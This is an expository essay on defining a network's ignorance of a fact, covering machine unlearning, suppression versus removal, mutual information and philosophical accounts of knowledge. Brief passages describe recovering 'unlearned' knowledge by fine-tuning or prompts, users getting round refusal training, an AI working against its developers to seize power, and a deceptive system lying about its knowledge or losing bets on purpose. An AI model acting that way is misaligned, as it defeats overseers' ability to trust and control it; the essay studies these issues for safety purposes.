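# Defining what a neural network does not know: mutual information, guessability and retraining without the data

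## What it means to say that a trained network does not know a fact

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It learned whatever it can state about history or chemistry during training. Its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour, hold what it learned. Because the weights contain no index of facts, saying that a model does not know something requires a definition. Researchers in information theory, privacy and machine unlearning (the attempt to make a trained model lose certain data, facts or abilities) have proposed several.

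Suppose someone asks a model when the World Health Organization was founded, and the model answers 1951 or says it does not know. The correct year is 1948. The user cannot tell from the reply which of four explanations applies. The model may never have learned the year, because the training text omitted it or mentioned it too rarely. It may have learned the year before its developer removed it. The year may still be in the weights, while later training keeps the model from stating it. Or the year may be in the weights and nobody has interfered with it, but the model fails to use it when the question is asked in this form.

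Models often fail to use knowledge they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer all four of a set of questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before they answered. The lead-up passage might help a model guess, so Calderon and colleagues picked facts that looked hard to guess.

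In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to score candidate answers from a model's internal activity. In 9% of their questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not generated the right answer once in 1,000 attempts.

Another probe, which takes much less work, is to give the model the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the correct answer. A token is a word or word fragment that a model reads or writes as a unit. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. But the first token also reveals part of the answer. If a model splits 1948 into "194" and "8", the first token leaves ten possible years, so a model with no idea of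 the date would be right about one time in ten. Sok and colleagues therefore call such errors "cue-recoverable" and treat whether the model had encoded the answer as a separate question.

A right answer is ambiguous too. Offered a choice between 1948 and 1949, a coin is right half the time.

### Removed and suppressed

Removal and suppression are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a developer who tries to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Knowledge is *removed* when the weights no longer contain it, and *suppressed* when the weights still contain it but the model does not express it under ordinary prompting. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) illustrates the difference with a network that recognises handwritten digits. An engineer deletes the output for "9", so the network gives every picture of a 9 some other label. The network may still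 contain all the information it had about the shape of a 9.

Experiments suggest that unlearning methods usually suppress information rather than delete it. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by reactivating internal features of the supposedly forgotten class. With most methods, the classifier could then recognize the class again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) recovered most of a set of "unlearned" facts by training the language model further on other facts. Some developers of unlearning methods aim only for suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, presents this as the more pragmatic choice because complete erasure is so hard to guarantee.

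"Suppressed" covers a range of conditions, some closer to removal than others. In the small networks studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), an output could become small while the feature behind it remained readable. The feature's internal contribution could also weaken merely because training continued on other outputs.

### Weights, training and chance

During training, a program takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this many times. Golatkar and colleagues write the whole procedure as a function A that turns a dataset D into weights, A(D).

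This function is random because the program draws the weights' starting values by chance and shuffles the text. Both depend on a random seed, a number that sets the computer's sequence of "chance" choices. Given the same data and seed, the idealised procedure always returns the same weights. When the seed isn't fixed, A(D) stands for a probability distribution over the weights that training might have produced.

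How much this matters depends on what one measures. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model of 300 million weights five times with both sources of chance free to vary. The standard deviation of the models' average prediction error across runs was only about 0.008, and it was nearly as large when either source varied alone. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small language models and found the course of training largely consistent from seed to seed, with a few outlying runs. But stable averages do not imply that two runs learn the same rare facts, let alone that their individual weights agree. A difference in weights between one run with a document and one run without it therefore does not show that the document had an effect, because two runs on identical data would also differ. One has to compare the distribution of possible training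 results with the document to the distribution without it.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of the same kind that starts from the weights of a finished model and generally uses far less data. Developers fine-tune a text predictor to make it a helpful assistant or to make it refuse certain requests. Many methods of unlearning, and many attempts to undo it, are forms of fine-tuning.

Unlearning also divides the training data D into a *forget set* F, whose effect should be absent, and a *retain set* R, which is everything else. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word "unlearning" should apply only where F is specified exactly, since refusal training, suppression and overwriting one answer with another have different aims. Papers on language models often use the term more loosely. Deeb and Roger's forget set, for instance, consists of questions about the facts that the model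 should lose.

The two usages differ because a fact is not a set of documents. The WHO's founding year may appear on thousands of pages, and other pages may imply it without stating it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France must also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. The training data do not settle this, so someone has to decide. An engineer also cannot look up the fact in the weights and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a trained model has no entries, unlike a training dataset, from which one can delete an entry much as from any database.

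### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Several of the definitions use three quantities from information theory. The first is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). If Y is an uncertain quantity that takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over all possible values and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually predict it, and a coin with two heads has none.

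*Mutual information* measures how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, when one learns something else. Let W be the something else, and let H(Y|W) be the entropy that remains in Y once W is known. Then

I(Y;W) = H(Y) − H(Y|W).

*A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) explains mutual information using a message sent over a noisy telephone line. The mutual information is how much the listener learns about the words the speaker sent. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the words sent and the words heard are statistically independent.

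In a thought experiment, an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether every document in the training set gives the WHO's founding year as 1948 (heads) or 1949 (tails). The experimenter then trains a model and passes the weights to an inspector who doesn't know how the coin fell. Before looking at the weights, the inspector has 1 bit of uncertainty about the year. If the inspector's method names the right year 90% of the time, whichever way the coin fell, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the inspector has gained about 0.53 bits. The weights must contain at least that much information about the year, and may contain more that a better inspector could extract.

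The third quantity compares two probability distributions. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of P from Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time (distribution P), but someone believes it is fair (distribution Q). The divergence is 0.53 bits, which is the average weight of evidence against fairness that each toss provides. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when the distributions are swapped. If the coin is fair and the belief is that it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

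The figure 0.53 has now appeared twice because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the beliefs one holds after looking and those one held before, and the inspector went from even odds to nine to one. KL divergence can also compare the distribution of weights that one training history produces with the distribution that another would have produced.

Mutual information is defined between random variables, but the WHO's founding year is fixed, and a developer normally has one model with one set of weights. Strictly speaking, a constant has zero entropy, so nothing can carry information about it. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss the information "in" a network. The experimenter's coin solved it by making 1949 a possible founding year too. A real developer has to imagine an alternative, and the right one depends on why someone is asking.

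### Who wants a definition, and for what

One interested party is a person who wants their data deleted. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still disputed. The person making the request cares about the effect of particular records on the model, so if it can state their birthday because a newspaper also printed it, that may not breach the request.

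A developer worried about hazardous knowledge has nearly the opposite concern. They care whether a malicious user can extract instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, and care little which document taught the model. Refusal training offers some protection, but users get round it with carefully written prompts, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune it away. Deeb and Roger therefore favour removing the information as the stronger guarantee, though they concede that safety may only require making it hard enough to reach. Deleting documents may also not be enough, because a model can generalise from the remaining data to content that resembles the deleted material, as Bogen and colleagues note.

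Some researchers want an AI system to lack certain facts so that the system itself cannot use them. In the post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger argues that a system working against its developers would find it harder to seize power if it knew no virology, or did not know who runs the laboratory and what countermeasures people have devised. Roger notes that a system can still learn a missing fact from a document it is given, or work the fact out, and he does not expect the approach to hold against radically superintelligent systems.

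### Two counterfactual questions

Most of the definitions start from one of two questions about how training would have turned out otherwise.

Deeb and Roger ask whether a network's weights after unlearning would be predictably different, beyond chance variation, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 rather than 1948. If not, the weights carry no information about the founding year. This condition can be expressed exactly using mutual information.

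Yoon and colleagues define unlearning by comparison with a model trained from scratch on only the retain set, which leaves out the data to be forgotten. The unlearned model should be statistically hard to distinguish from this retrained model.

The answers to the two questions can differ. A developer who replaces every weight with random noise has removed the founding year, so the model is ignorant by the first question. It fails by the second, because training on the retain set would have produced a working model. For the reverse case, let the forget set contain every page that states the founding year, and let the retain set contain a page about the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A model trained on the retain set can work out the year by subtraction, so an unlearned model that matches it meets the retraining standard but may still answer "1948".

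Whether that second model is ignorant by the first question depends on whether the anniversary page also changes in the imagined world where the WHO began in 1949. If that page now gives the date as 1999, the weights vary with the fact and the model still holds information about it. If only the pages that state the founding year outright change, the weights need not vary, and the model counts as ignorant of a date it can work out.

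A definition of ignorance has to specify what it varies (a fact or a set of documents), what it holds fixed, and who is observing the network. A member of the public sees only the replies to prompts, while someone with a copy of the weights can inspect or fine-tune them. Golatkar and colleagues define forgetting for an observer who has the weights, because a guarantee about the weights covers every observer, including those who use methods not yet invented. Whatever an observer computes from the weights, the KL divergence between the distributions of the results under two training histories cannot exceed the divergence between the distributions of the weights. However, this definition also counts traces of a fact that neither the model nor anyone else could ever use.

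## Ignorance as zero mutual information between the weights and the answer

Deeb and Roger put their question about a WHO founded in 1949 into an equation. Let Y be the correct answer to some question, and let θ be the weights that ordinary training produces. Both are random quantities, and θ depends on Y because the training text does. An unlearning procedure U then turns θ into new weights U(θ). Deeb and Roger count the information about the question as fully removed if and only if

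I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

In their example Y has two possible values, 1948 and 1949. Since zero mutual information means independence, the condition amounts to

P(U(θ) = w | Y = 1948) = P(U(θ) = w | Y = 1949) for every set of weights w.

Training followed by unlearning may produce many different networks, but it must produce the same networks, with the same frequencies, in a world where the WHO began in 1948 as in one where it began in 1949. Using the final weights to guess which world they came from is then no better than tossing a coin.

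Refusal training fails this condition. A model that declines to discuss the WHO gives the same replies in both worlds, but its weights still differ. The equation also describes a process rather than a single set of weights, so to show that one particular model is ignorant, a developer has to argue about the other models that the same process would have produced.

### From accuracy to bits

An inspector who examines the weights and picks the right one of two equally likely years 90% of the time, whichever year is true, gains 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the year. This is all the information the weights contain about the year if every set of weights leaves the best possible inspector exactly 90% sure.

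Accuracy alone doesn't determine the mutual information, though. Suppose that 80% of training runs produce weights that reveal the year with certainty, and the other 20% produce weights that contain no information about it. The inspector is always right in the first case and right half the time in the second, so its accuracy is again 90%, but the weights hold 0.8 bits on average. For two equally likely years, 90% accuracy by the best possible inspector is compatible with anything from 0.53 to 0.8 bits.

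Near chance, the lower figure becomes very small. An inspector who is right 60% of the time may have found only 0.03 bits. So even if a developer reports a small fraction of a bit, the weights could still give an observer a useful edge over many questions.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also infer information from accuracy. They train a simple classifier to tell from an unlearned language model's internal activity whether a text was in the forget set. They argue that a classifier with few errors must have found some information, citing Fano's inequality, a standard bound that relates error rates to mutual information. The form they print is uninformative for two equally likely labels, because the lower bound it gives on the error rate is never positive. The sharper version for two labels, which gives the 0.53 bits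 above, does support their conclusion.

### Erasers that write a wrong answer

Overwriting a fact with a falsehood can leave all the information about it in the weights. Suppose U finds the founding year in the weights and always replaces it with the other candidate. The model's accuracy drops from 100% to zero, but anyone who knows how U works can ask the model for the year and choose the other candidate, so the full bit remains. Similarly, a comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* points out that if a perfect editing tool replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, an attacker could notice the pattern and swap the answers back.

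With more candidates, an eraser can pick a wrong answer at random. Suppose four years are equally likely, so that an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and U writes one of the three wrong years. An observer who reads "1951" can rule out only that year. The three remaining years leave log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty, so the weights still hold 2 − 1.585 = 0.415 bits of information about the answer. The observer's chance of naming the right year has risen from one in four to one in three. For k equally likely answers, the weights still hold log₂ [k/(k − 1)] bits, which falls to 0.014 bits when k is 100.

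These small leaks add up. If a developer releases two versions of the model and draws a fresh wrong year for each, someone with both can gain about 0.8 bits.

Random Incorrect Answer, one of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger test, goes further in this direction. Despite the name, they write a text asserting each wrong option for every multiple-choice question, and train the model on all of these texts. Only the true option has no such text, so if the network kept a perfect record of its unlearning data, an observer could recover the answer by elimination. How much of that record survives has to be tested by experiment. Deeb and Roger's recovery experiments brought back most of the facts, though this could also be because the original knowledge was never removed.

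A model can still contain the original knowledge when it gives a wrong answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked three unlearned versions of a model in what year, according to a news article, a television presenter had hosted a party. The correct answer is 2005. The models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a decoder that the researchers had trained to read answers from the network's internal activity recovered 2005 from all three.

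To leave zero bits, a developer must remove the old trace and choose a new answer in a way that does not depend on the truth. The developer could draw the answer at random from all four years, including the correct one, so that a quarter of the resulting models would state the correct year. The developer could also write "1948" into every model, whatever the real founding year. In the actual world that model answers correctly, but it is still ignorant under the definition, just as a stopped clock carries no information about the time even when it happens to be right. The developer must not look up the correct year in order to avoid it, because the new answer would then depend on the truth.

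In a more practical variant from Roger's post, a developer would plant false statements among the training documents so that the model cannot tell which statements are true. This would leave zero bits only if neither the number nor the style of the documents favored the true year over the false ones. Roger reports that the simplest version, which he and Deeb tried, did not work.

Random answers can also reveal that something was erased. Golatkar and colleagues trained an image classifier to give random labels to the pictures it was supposed to forget. Its confidence on those pictures fell to around chance level, quite unlike that of a network that had never seen them. An observer could use this difference to pick out the forgotten pictures, so the procedure might reveal more about them than the original network did. But this leak concerns which pictures someone asked to remove. The equation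 covers only the chosen Y, so an eraser can leave zero bits about the answer to a question and still reveal that an answer used to be there.

### One world, one set of weights

Mutual information needs a probability for each possible answer, and the world supplies only one answer. For a way to speak of the information in a single network, Golatkar and colleagues refer their readers to Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, who measure it as the length of a description. They choose one distribution over weights, P, before seeing the training data and another, Q, afterwards. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is then the cost of describing the trained weights to someone who knows only P. Since most weights need no great precision, they look for the Q that minimises

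E_Q[L_D(w)] + β KL(Q‖P),

where L_D(w) is the prediction error on the training data D and β sets how much a bit of description may cost in accuracy. Weights that one can blur without harm add little to the total.

This works for a single network, but it gives a total for the whole training set and doesn't separate out the share that belongs to the WHO's founding year. It also depends on P and Q, which Achille and colleagues call arbitrary choices. They show that the average of KL(Q‖P) becomes the mutual information between weights and data if the dataset comes from a known distribution and P is the average outcome of training on such datasets. They add that knowing that distribution is generally unrealistic.

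For a single question, a developer needs much less, only a list of the answers that count as possible and a probability for each. The probabilities hardly matter for deciding whether the mutual information is exactly zero, because zero means that every answer on the list leads to the same distribution of weights. If that is true when 1948 and 1949 are equally likely, it is also true when one of them has a probability of 99%. The choice of list does matter, because an eraser that makes 1948 indistinguishable from 1949 may leave both easy to distinguish from 1850.

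When mutual information is above zero, its size depends on the prior. Someone who is already 99% sure that the year is 1948 has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so even a model that plainly states the year can hold no more than 0.08 bits about it. An assurance that "less than a tenth of a bit remains" is therefore meaningless unless the prior is also given.

One can use a prior without believing that the WHO's founding year was decided by chance. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study procedures that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. Their standard of success must hold for every possible dataset, and its only randomness comes from the algorithms. To count how many bits a model stores about its data, however, they draw the dataset from an "analysis distribution" chosen for that purpose. The coin toss between 1948 and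 1949 can serve the same purpose.

Golatkar and colleagues take a similar step when they connect information to retraining. They let the forget set be random, and let Y be any attribute that depends on it. With S for their unlearning procedure and f for whatever an observer computes from the weights, they prove that

I(Y; f(S(w))) ≤ E[ KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | R) ) ],

where R is the retain set, S₀ is a procedure that makes no use of the forget set, and E averages over possible forget sets. If the unlearned weights look just like weights made without the forget set, an observer cannot learn anything about the forget set from them.

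The definition also depends on randomness in training. If the training program is deterministic and the observer knows the random seed, each founding year leads to exactly one set of weights. Even if the two sets differ only in the last decimal place of a single weight, the observer can tell them apart, so the weights still carry the full bit of information about the founding year.

Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, ran into this problem when they tried to measure how much one training example contributes to the weights. With a fixed seed, the divergences they wanted to compute became infinite. Their remedy is to add random noise with covariance Σ to the weights. For a deterministic training program the measure then becomes

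½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ),

where w are the weights trained with the example and w₋ᵢ those trained without it. This is a squared distance in units of the noise, so minute differences count for almost nothing. The price is that someone has to decide how much noise to add, and with it how large a difference must be before it matters.

Several groups avoid imaginary worlds by letting something else vary:

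- Reisizadeh and colleagues stay with one trained model and let the answer vary from question to question. They prove that the information about the answer in a model's output can be zero while the information in its internal activity is as large as one likes.
- Goel and colleagues let the text vary, and Y records whether it belonged to the forget set.
- In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), the mutual information concerns the model's outputs, with an explicit prior on the label that an observer tries to detect.
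- Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, define removal as reducing the mutual information between a network's internal activity and its outputs, and they state that they do not count the weights themselves as representations.

Researchers can estimate quantities like these from the model they have, which is a large practical advantage, but these quantities differ from the mutual information between the weights and the answer. If a network answers "1948" for the WHO and "1945" for the United Nations, its answers vary with the questions, but that is no evidence about what its weights would have been had the WHO begun a year later. The weights can also hold knowledge that is hard to find in the network's internal activity. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers find little in the activity of models unlearned with one well-known method, although carefully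 written prompts can still extract the knowledge.

### What else changes when the year changes

The equation assumes a chain of steps in which the answer Y shapes the training data D, training turns D into θ, and unlearning turns θ into U(θ). The training program and the unlearning procedure fix the last two steps. The first step requires a rule for what the corpus would have contained if the answer had been different, and Deeb and Roger's definition does not specify one.

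On a narrow reading, only the sentences that state the founding year change. *COFFEQA* (2026), a system for producing question-answering data, uses a language model to make this kind of change to single passages. The model replaces the original answer and any references that depend on it grammatically, and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. On a wide reading, everything that follows from the different year changes too.

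The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the same weights when a model has lost every page stating the founding year but still works it out from the fiftieth anniversary in 1998. On the narrow reading, the weights hold 0 bits about the founding year, and the model would answer "1948" even in the world where that is wrong. On the wide reading, they hold 1 bit, because the anniversary changes with the founding year and the model is right in both worlds.

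The two readings can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a corpus contradicts itself by saying that the WHO began in 1949 and celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A network trained on it might become less sure of every date connected with the organisation. If an eraser then removed all the dates but left that uncertainty, an inspector could infer from it that the coin had landed on 1949. The weights would hold some information on the narrow reading but none on the wide one, where the contradiction never arises.

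Golatkar and colleagues' inequality fits the narrow reading, since the retain set stays fixed while the forget set varies. This reading suits a person who wants particular records to have no effect. A developer who worries about what users can extract has more reason to prefer the wide reading, because a user benefits as much from an answer the model works out as from one it remembers. But to reach zero bits under the wide reading, the model must also lose the anniversary and every other date that would have changed with the founding date, however harmless.

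The wide reading has a second difficulty, familiar to philosophers who study counterfactuals, which is that it doesn't pick out one alternative world. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem for attempts to change single facts in a trained model in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They ask where the British prime minister would live if he or she no longer lived at 10 Downing Street. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking to the possible world most similar to ours, but Hase and colleagues find that it is often unclear which world that is. For stranger changes, such as a moon made of cheese, they doubt that anyone could begin to list the consequences.

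Even the WHO's founding year raises the problem. Governments signed the organisation's constitution in 1946, and it took effect in April 1948, once enough of them had ratified it. If the WHO had begun in 1949 instead, governments might have ratified the constitution more slowly, or they might have signed it a year later. These histories would produce different documents. One could assign a probability to each history and let the corpus be random even once the year is known, but those probabilities would also have to be chosen.

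Hase and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using synthetic data. They generate a corpus of noisy sentences from a database of facts, train a language model on it from scratch, and calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same sentences. The rules that generate the corpus determine what depends on what, and an experimenter could change one fact and regenerate every sentence. The world this corpus describes is much simpler than the one web pages describe.

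Even with the corpus settled, it is hard to predict how far a change will spread through the weights. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained models on generated documents that assume a falsehood, then probed related beliefs. For example, a model that treats the discovery of a new planet in 2025 as real should also predict new astronomy textbooks. In a model with 3 billion weights, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but unrelated beliefs shifted too. A model with 8 billion weights mostly kept its unrelated beliefs, but its related ones did not always change. A developer therefore cannot find the traces of a fact just by listing what the fact logically implies.

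### Questions that nobody could guess

Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is knows that it was not founded a million years ago, and unlearning the founding year should not require destroying such general knowledge.

Without the restriction, knowledge of related facts counts as knowledge of the answer. Suppose the WHO's founding year is equally likely to be any year from 1900 to 1999, which gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of uncertainty. Suppose also that an eraser has removed the founding year, but the model still knows that the WHO is a United Nations agency and that the UN dates from 1945. If this narrows the date to the ten years from 1945 to 1954, about 3.32 bits of uncertainty remain. On the wide reading, the weights therefore hold the other 3.32 bits, half the total. Yet few people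 would say that this model knows when the WHO began. To reach zero, the eraser would also have to remove what the model knows about the UN.

When the only candidates are 1948 and 1949, general knowledge of this sort doesn't help, so any remaining information must have come from something more specific. Golatkar and colleagues use a different correction for guessing, one of several possible. They note that one can always infer some properties of unseen data. For example, a picture from a collection of faces very likely shows two eyes. They therefore count only what an observer can learn beyond what the retain set already implies.

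The restriction also removes the conflict over how to rewrite the corpus. If nothing else in the training data bears on the answer, changing the sentences that state the answer already changes everything that follows from it, so the narrow and wide readings are the same.

By that standard, the WHO's founding year is an awkward example. A model couldn't choose between 1948 and 1949 from general knowledge of history, but it could work out the year from a page about the WHO's fiftieth anniversary. For their experiments, Deeb and Roger set a stricter condition than the definition, which is that a fact should be infeasible to guess even using the rest of the training data.

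One of their datasets meets it almost perfectly. It contains randomly generated names, each with a randomly generated year of birth, which they teach to the model by fine-tuning. Here the prior is real, because a random number generator drew each year and could have drawn another. No other document depends on the result. A developer could redraw the years, repeat the fine-tuning and unlearning many times, and compare the resulting weights without imagining a different history.

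Dangerous knowledge is rarely so isolated from other knowledge. Roger expects that models with enough time to think could rediscover some of the information he wants to remove. On the wide reading, the weights keep information about such a fact as long as they contain the science that implies it.

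## Information in the weights that cannot be used

The zero-information definition treats every trace of a fact alike. A network that states the WHO's founding year on request fails it, and so does one whose only trace of the year is in the last decimal place of one weight. Flint considered whether a trace that nobody can use amounts to knowledge, with AI in mind, in a sequence of posts called *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021). The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly learns a great deal about the people it lives with. Flint wanted a definition that would reveal such knowledge from the machine's internal state, because a deceptive system could lie about what it knows or lose bets on purpose.

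### The computer and its case

Flint imagines a computer in a shipping container. It scans the container with a camera, finds a certain object and records the object's position in memory. An experimenter would measure what the computer has learned by setting up the container many times, with the object in different places, and calculating the mutual information between the object's position and the computer's physical state. The mutual information rises as the computer scans, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how the memory represents positions.

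But the light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's case, where each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time, these changes also accumulate a lot of information about where the object is. So if knowledge is mutual information, the case may know as much as the computer.

A second counterexample concerns self-knowledge. Suppose a computer uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. It is surely learning something about itself, but the mutual information between any variable and itself is just its entropy, I(X;X) = H(X), so the measure doesn't reflect what the computer has learned. A rock has equally perfect information about itself. One commenter asked whether some part of the computer doesn't accumulate knowledge about the whole. The information between the memory and the processor does rise, which accounts for the computer's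 learning, but the measure still assigns the rock perfect information about itself. A similar problem arises for language models. If Y is a fact about the weights themselves, such as whether the first one is positive, the weights hold complete information about Y, even if the model has no way to answer the question.

Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because it must also be useful and accessible. If so, a model whose weights hold no information is ignorant, as the zero-information definition says. The definition can still be too strict, because a model may hold information it cannot use and so fail the definition without knowing anything.

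### Noise, priors and a simpler starting point

Several readers defended mutual information. One argued that the imprints on the case depend on many things besides the object, and that an observer who is uncertain about those other influences may learn nothing from the imprints. The reader compared this to a *one-time pad*, a cipher that combines a message A with an equally long string of random bits B:

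C = A ⊕ B,

where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. Someone who sees only C learns nothing about A, because every message remains as likely as before. Someone who also has B can recover A exactly.

Ordinary noise doesn't hide information this well. Suppose the object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each imprint indicates the correct side 51% of the time. A single imprint then holds only 0.0003 bits about the side. But if the imprints' errors are independent, a majority vote among 10,000 of them is right about 98% of the time. The reply therefore works only if the unknown influences mask all the imprints jointly, as B masks C.

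Another reader noted that the case's information depends on very subtle differences, so it should vanish under coarser measurement, whereas the computer's record would survive. Commenting on Flint's opening post, duck_master similarly suggested that what a rock knows depends on the level of description. It contains traces of human affairs at the level of quantum physics, but not at the level of visible cracks and chemical composition. Harutyunyan and colleagues' remedy of adding noise to the weights has the same effect as coarser measurement, but it seems better suited to rocks than to networks, because a network's weights are a digital file that anyone with a copy can read exactly.

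A third reader preferred to define knowledge simply as mutual information and build richer notions on that definition. Information would then count as *accessible* for a goal if it helped its holder achieve that goal. If an event slightly rearranges a sleeping person's cells and the person never notices, the cells hold information about the event, but that information isn't accessible for any goal. This approach keeps the mathematics simple, but someone still has to choose the goals.

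### Knowledge that nobody acts on

Flint (2021) also tried to define knowledge through action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a computer-driven go-kart that uses a camera to plan its turns. If someone swaps a right turn for a left turn at the last moment, the go-kart takes the left turn worse than it would after a normal approach. The swap makes no difference to a simpler go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, even if that go-kart also records everything its sensors detect. Flint proposed to measure knowledge by how much such a swap hurts performance, so the simpler go-kart's recorded data would not count as knowledge.

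A definition of knowledge that looks only at actions fails when a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and the ship sinks before anyone uses it. It would be odd to deny that there was ever any knowledge on board. Suppressed knowledge in a network is like that map. If a model has learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous but never acts on it, the definition would count the model as ignorant. Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment that people call the map knowledge because they expect someone to be able to read it. If so, whether the ship carried knowledge depends partly on who might have come aboard.

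### Certainty and tracking

Philosophers had linked knowledge to information long before anyone asked about language models. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised a book he had published two years earlier. Mutual information is an average over many possible signals, and Dretske wanted the content of a single one. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

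P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading rules out an empty tank. Knowledge is then belief that such information causes.

Dretske gives three reasons for demanding certainty. If 90% were enough, a signal could make each of two claims 91% likely and so carry both, yet not carry their conjunction, which might be only 83% likely. Information could also disappear along a chain of signals, each of which passed the threshold. And nobody knows that a ball drawn from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls is red. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the demand for certainty was a mistake, but that Dretske's general plan could survive it. Dretske answers the worry that nothing is ever certain by treating some conditions as fixed. The gauge's spring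 might have weakened, but in ordinary circumstances he sets the probability of that to zero.

This standard of ignorance is lax. Weights that leave the best inspector 90% sure that the WHO began in 1948 hold 0.53 bits, but by this standard they do not carry the information that it began in 1948. A developer could make every such model count as "ignorant" by writing in the wrong year in one training run out of a hundred, yet an attacker would be satisfied with an answer that is right 99% of the time.

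Under Dretske's causal requirement, a system can have information and still lack knowledge. Someone who glances round a room of 28 people may have that information in their visual experience without believing that there were 28, because they did not count. Similarly, the founding year might be in a network's weights without affecting its answers.

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his 1981 book, asks what a person would have believed if things had been different. A person S knows that p if and only if:

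1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. if p were not true, S would not believe that p;
4. if p were true, S would believe that p.

Under the third condition, a traveller who looks at a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché ones does not know that it is a barn. The fourth condition is not redundant, because it also covers situations slightly different from the actual one. In one of Nozick's cases, newspapers truthfully report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One reader misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead, but would have stopped believing it after seeing them, so Nozick says that this reader does not know. Both conditions concern only situations close to the actual one, so a belief need not survive every imaginable change.

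Nozick's account agrees with the zero-information definition that a model does not know the year if its developer writes "1948" into every model, whatever the real year, because such a model fails his third condition. The two disagree about a model that learned the year from one obscure page that a slightly different training run would have missed. This model arguably fails the fourth condition, although anyone can get the year from it by asking. On Nozick's account, whether a network knows a suppressed fact depends on what it means for a network to believe something. If belief requires a readiness to state the fact, the network fails the second condition.

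Nozick's theory also requires that the method of forming a belief stay the same in the imagined situation where the belief is false. For example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. She still seems to know that he is well, and the requirement allows for this because her method is looking at him. A network might likewise recall the WHO's founding year from a page that states it or work it out from the fiftieth anniversary, and it can lose the first method while keeping the second.

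Reynolds (2026) explains in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a model working only from its training text has no current connection to the world, so a change that occurs after training cannot affect its output. This hardly matters for the founding year, because the imagined difference begins before training. But suppose a model correctly names a government minister, and the closest situation in which that answer is wrong is one where the minister resigned this morning. The model fails the third condition because it would still give the same name in that situation, even though its weights contain the right answer.

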